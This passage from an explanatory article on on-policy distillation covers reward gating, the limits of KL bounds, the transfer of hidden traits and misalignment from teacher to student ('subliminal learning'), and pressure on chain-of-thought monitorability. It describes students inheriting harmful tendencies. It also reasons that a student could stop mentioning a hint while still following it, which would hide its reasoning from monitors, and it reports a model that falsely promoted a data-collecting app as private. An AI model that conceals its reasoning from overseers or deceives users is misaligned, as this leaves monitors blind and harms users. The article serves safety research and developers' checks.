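| A | 1 | −10 | +1.04 |
| B | 0 | −4 | −1.04 |
| C | 0 | −6 | −0.35 |
| D | 0 | −8 | +0.35 |

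Each total is a sum over tokens, so the same factor can multiply every token's log-ratio, which preserves the token-level detail. But in the example, using one factor for the whole group gives rollout D a positive advantage even though it is wrong, because the teacher gave it a low score too. With only four rollouts, a correlation of this size could easily be due to chance.

A gate is a simpler design, in which the verifier's result determines whether the teacher's scores for an answer are used. Liu and colleagues use a gate when they apply self-distillation only to successful rollouts. Their rule would also have filtered out the loops in Cui and colleagues' collapsed run, since an unfinished answer can't pass the verifier.

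But a verifier is least useful for the students that are most likely to collapse. Qwen3-1.7B-Base solved 0.2% of the AIME problems before training. At that rate, 98% of groups of eight rollouts contain no right answer, so there is no correlation to compute and nothing for a gate to let through. Masking by length and a supervised warm-up don't depend on the student already getting right answers.

### Is reverse KL unhackable?

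A student that closely matches its teacher's probabilities over whole responses is nearly guaranteed to perform about as well. Pinsker's inequality states that the probability of any event can differ between two distributions by at most √(KL/2). If the reverse KL over whole responses is 0.02 nats, the student's accuracy and its rate of unfinished answers are each within 10 percentage points of the teacher's. The student can still have the teacher's faults, but it can't develop serious new ones.

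A low KL per token gives no such protection, because the gaps add up over the answer. In the collapsed run, the student hit the length limit in 99.4% of its answers and the teacher in 2.1%. The KL divergence between their distributions over whole answers must be at least as large as the divergence between their probabilities for any one event, which for hitting the limit is 3.8 nats. Spread over 8,160 tokens, that is less than 0.0005 nats per token. The real gap in that run may have been larger, but a student can almost never finish an answer and still have an average this small. The claim therefore holds only for the KL over whole answers, which developers rarely optimise. The usual training step reduces the KL per token instead.

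## What else can per-token training change besides task performance?

A student that closely matches its teacher can pick up the teacher's preferences and flaws along with its skills. The method used to restore instruction-following from an earlier checkpoint can also pass on a tendency to give harmful advice, and experiments have confirmed this even when the teacher only scores text the student wrote. Per-token training could also affect the written reasoning that developers read for signs of misbehaviour. Because the teacher scores every token of that reasoning, it could become a worse guide to how the model reached its answer, though the evidence for this is thinner and mostly indirect.

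### A preference passed on through numbers

Cloud and colleagues (2025) gave the name subliminal learning to the transfer of a trait through text that has nothing to do with it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the basic design:

1. A system prompt tells the teacher that it loves cats, and the teacher continues lists of three-digit numbers.
2. A filter discards every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
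3. A student fine-tunes on the remaining lists without seeing the system prompt.
4. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal, and it names cats more often than before.

Cloud and colleagues also found that students became misaligned after training on a misaligned teacher's numbers, code and reasoning. All of these students trained on sampled text, but a separate experiment on handwritten digits used output values. The student learned to match extra teacher outputs that didn't represent any digit, and still acquired the teacher's trait.

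Transfer failed between language models with independent starting weights. Cloud and colleagues' theorem suggests why a shared start matters. Let d be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait. On any input, the teacher's outputs then differ from the starting model's by about Jd, where J holds the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. If the student has the same starting weights and takes one gradient step to reduce the squared gap, its weights move in the direction JᵀJd. The dot product of this direction with the teacher's change is

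d · JᵀJd = |Jd|² ≥ 0.

So to first order, imitating the teacher on any input never moves the student away from the trait. The calculation uses the same J for both models, which requires them to share a starting point.

*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) points out that the theorem assumes a single step from the shared weights. The theorem also gives the direction of the change but not its size, and |Jd|² can be tiny on inputs where the trait barely affects the outputs. The calculation doesn't depend on who wrote the input, so it probably extends to on-policy distillation, where the student writes the text.

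### The tokens on which teachers disagree

Schrodi and colleagues (2025) traced the transfer to a small set of positions where teachers with different traits would predict different next tokens. Leaving these divergence tokens out of fine-tuning eliminated the transfer, according to Nief and colleagues' summary.

In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) looked for the same pattern in ordinary reasoning text. They trained two versions of Qwen3-32B on 22 short scenarios, one to accept a risk of harming people in pursuit of a goal and the other to avoid that risk. They then had both versions answer the same science and mathematics questions, and trained student models with different base models on the correct answers. In a separate test, the students had to choose between completing a task and avoiding a stated risk to people.

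About 2% of positions were divergence tokens, often ordinary words such as "how" and "rather". The table shows how many percentage points more often the harm-avoiding teacher's student chose the safe option than the harm-accepting teacher's student did.

| Tokens left out of training | Qwen2.5-7B | Granite-4.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7 | 23.5 |
| Random tokens, same number | 27.1 | 26.1 |
| Divergence tokens | 19.6 | 9.5 |

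These few tokens therefore had a large influence, but masking them left a clear difference between the students. Having another model rewrite the answers didn't remove the difference either.

The signal that carries a trait can also be spread over a whole text. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) replaced a teacher's numbers with random draws that kept only how often each number occurred, so no number depended on the prompt or the numbers before it. These lists still produced 40 to 92% of the original transfer in the small model Pythia-160M, but only 5 to 36% in OLMo-1B.

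### When the teacher only scores

In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher only scores it, so the teacher's text can't carry a trait. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, tested whether the scores alone can pass one on. They made each teacher by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on one kind of harmful answer, such as bad medical advice, then used it to train a fresh copy of the original model. The table shows the percentage of the student's answers after training that were misaligned but coherent. For comparison, the rate was 6.7% for the original model and 83.3% for the teachers.

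| Training | Varied everyday requests | Mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's text | 57.6 | 25.6 |
| Full distributions on the teacher's text | 71.5 | 31.8 |
| On-policy, sampled-token scores | 67.2 | 24.5 |

(Another table in the paper gives 28.0 instead of 31.8.)

On-policy scoring passed on more misalignment than fine-tuning did when the prompts were everyday requests. Training on mathematics problems passed on much less, but the rate of misalignment still rose well above the original model's.

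Askin and colleagues tested whether training only amplified harmful answers that the student already wrote occasionally. They removed misaligned rollouts before each update, keeping 80 to 85% of all rollouts. After three passes through the data, the student was as misaligned as it was without the filter. Checking the training text for harmful content is therefore not enough if the teacher is misaligned. An aligned teacher also brought misaligned students close to their original behaviour.

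In these experiments, student and teacher began as the same model. Tang and Yen tested on-policy distillation with students that began as different models from their teachers, which were again versions of Qwen3-32B. Qwen2.5-7B chose the safe option 28.4% of the time after training with the harm-accepting teacher's scores and 35.8% with the harm-avoiding teacher's. For Granite-4.1-8B, the figures were 33.4% and 42.5%. A teacher's scores can therefore shift a student's choices even when the two don't begin as the same model. These gaps are smaller than those from training on the teachers' text, but the two experiments used different sets of questions.

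Tang, Anand and Paulo tested the full-vocabulary version with teachers trained on documents that described an animal, such as the bear, as people's favourite. The students continued ordinary web text, and a filter removed passages that mentioned the animal. The preference for bears still passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models.

Part of the explanation is that the teacher can give "bear" an unusually high probability at a position where the student wrote something else, and the loss passes this on even though the word never appears in the text. Tokens related to the animal were among the teacher's ten most likely tokens more than a hundred times as often as among the untrained model's. Transfer fell sharply when the researchers trained on only the ten most likely tokens and excluded 43 tokens that spell the names of ten animals. Transfer from Pythia-160M to a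 larger Pythia model almost vanished, but some remained when the student and teacher had the same base model. Askin and colleagues' results need a broader explanation, because sampled-token distillation doesn't directly reveal the probabilities of unwritten words.

### Traits that did not transfer

Subliminal learning through numbers is often fragile. Nief and colleagues found that a preference for dolphins did not transfer in Qwen2.5-7B, and that no preference transferred in Llama 3.1. Transfer also depended on the system prompt. One Qwen student was trained on numbers from a teacher that preferred wolves. When tested with the same system prompt as in training, the student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers. Without a system prompt, it did so in only 12.9%, compared with 8.9% before training.

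They also found that the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of restricting the changes with LoRA. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports the same result. But Tang, Anand and Paulo did get transfer when they trained all of Pythia-160M's weights, so LoRA isn't always necessary. Askin and colleagues' results with Llama 3.1 show that a model can inherit misalignment through ordinary language even when numbers have no effect on it.

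Even when a trait transfers, it may not extend to related behavior. Tang and Yen's student models differed in how they weighed a goal against harm to people, but not consistently in how often they refused harmful requests. When the teachers were versions of a Mistral model, Granite students hardly differed.

Developers can also use distillation to pass on a wanted trait. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) reports that on-policy distillation transferred a teacher's safety behaviour better than training on the teacher's text. In *SafeSteer* (2026), the teacher refused nearly every harmless request, but a localised form of on-policy distillation passed on its safety behaviour without making the student refuse harmless requests too.

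### Training pressure on written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer, and monitorable if a reader can detect a particular behaviour from it. A chain of thought can have one property without the other. For example, it might state that the model followed a hint but describe the model's other reasons inaccurately.

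A final reward affects reasoning only through the outcome. If a program passes its tests, the verifier gives it a reward of 1 whether the reasoning describes an honest solution or a plan to cheat. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that reasoning may therefore contain things that training discourages in the output, such as an intention to misbehave.

The teacher scores the student's reasoning directly. Suppose a user hints that the answer is B, and the student writes "The user suggested B" with probability 0.3. A teacher that ignores hints might give that sentence a probability of 0.01, which is a log-ratio of −3.4. The answer "B" may get almost no penalty if the reasoning before it already supports B, just as the wrong "14" got none in rollout C. The student could then learn to stop mentioning the hint while still following it. This is an inference from how the scores work,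 not an experimental result.

Imitation can also preserve good reasoning. If the teacher writes readable text and mentions the hints it follows, its scores favour a student that does the same. A final reward doesn't provide this protection. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) recounts that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained with GRPO on final rewards and no supervised warm-up, mixed languages in its reasoning and was hard to read. However, OpenAI's *evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that reinforcement learning at current scales doesn't seem to reduce monitorability much.

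In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI says its practice is to withhold the chain of thought from automated graders during reinforcement learning. In some runs, the graders were accidentally given access to it. Redwood Research, an outside AI safety organisation, reviewed OpenAI's report on these runs, *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, and mostly agreed with its analysis. A distillation teacher measures how likely text is, not whether it looks good, so it may distort reasoning differently from a grader. But it still applies the kind of direct pressure that OpenAI's practice is meant to avoid.

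### Experiments on reasoning text

Teacher scores can change how a student reasons. *Muted Distillation* (Zhang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter agent on office tasks with a 397-billion-parameter teacher. Reasoning made up 79% of the tokens in the student's responses. On questions about a large document archive, distillation increased the student's output from 24,400 to 36,000 tokens per task, although the teacher used 19,900. Nearly all the extra reasoning consisted of tokens on which the student and teacher already agreed, so the scores did little to discourage it.

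The reasoning also affected how the teacher scored the student's actions. Over the first eight tokens after the reasoning, the KL divergence between the student and teacher averaged 0.10 when the teacher's context included the reasoning and 0.35 when it didn't. This fits the concern in the hint example that the teacher corrects an answer less when it is conditioned on the reasoning that led to it.

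Zhang and colleagues' method hides the reasoning from the teacher and scores only the visible text and commands after it. The student reached 37.7% accuracy, compared with 35.0% for ordinary distillation on the same questions, and wrote 57% fewer tokens. Scoring the reasoning was therefore unnecessary for good results on this task. The experiment measured accuracy and length but not faithfulness.

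Extra information in the teacher's prompt can also change the reasoning. Kim and colleagues' self-distilled students used fewer words that express uncertainty. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) studied students trained on written solutions and found that models that had seen the answer often stated it early instead of deriving it. Training on their solutions lowered the student's MATH-500 score by 16.2 points.

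The best support for the reply comes from Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*. They applied self-distillation only to reasoning tokens, using a teacher prompt that favoured explaining the role of hints, new evidence or pressure to deceive. They tested three models with three monitors each, and monitorability rose in all nine combinations, by 0.01 to 11.4 points on a 100-point scale.

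The size of the improvement is uncertain because a model may give the hinted answer without being influenced by the hint. Suppose it gives that answer 80% of the time with the hint and 40% without, and the monitor reports the hint's influence in 70% of the cases where the model saw the hint and gave that answer. The monitor could then have detected anywhere from 40% to 100% of the answers that the hint caused. Monitorability still rose in eight of the nine combinations when the score used the lower bound.

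A model's reasoning can become more monitorable without its behaviour improving. In one example, the model had to advertise a privacy app that secretly collected user data. Before training, the model rejected deception in its reasoning but still promoted the app as private in its answer. After self-distillation, its answer was just as deceptive, but in its reasoning it now openly linked the deception to the pressure for downloads. Fu and colleagues caution that their scores don't establish greater faithfulness.

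Training can make a model's reasoning less faithful even when it uses no token-level scores. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan et al., 2026) studied reinforcement learning with three kinds of pressure to reason briefly. It measured faithfulness by how much the reasoning helped another model predict answers to similar questions. Faithfulness fell in 11 of 15 settings, mostly because the trained models answered less consistently, while monitorability mostly did not decline.

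### What a developer could check

A developer can test the teacher, and the student before and after training, on behaviour outside the training task. Refusals are worth testing even when the training data is harmless, because *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that distillation on ordinary tasks could make students comply with more harmful requests. Nief and colleagues' results are a reason to vary the system prompt. Training a second student with an otherwise similar teacher that lacks the suspected trait would help separate the trait's effect from that of distillation itself.

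Testing only the teacher could be misleading. When Tang, Anand and Paulo moved the statements about bears from the end of the teacher's training documents to the beginning, the teacher's preference stayed about as strong, but much less of it reached the student. Traits that nobody suspects are also hard to test for. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) proposes a method for finding and blocking subliminal transfer without knowing the trait in advance. For reasoning text, OpenAI has released monitorability tests that developers could run before and after distillation.

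The tokens with the largest scores are also worth inspecting, preferably alongside scores from a version of the teacher without the suspected trait, because the ordinary log-ratio includes differences in skill and style. *EOPSA* (2026) warns that giving a teacher extra safety instructions changes its style, so irrelevant tokens dilute the safety signal. Reading the tokens may reveal little if they are words like "how" and "rather", but a developer can retrain the student without them and see whether its behaviour changes. A list of the largest scores would have missed the extra reasoning in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, which consisted almost entirely of tokens with scores near zero.
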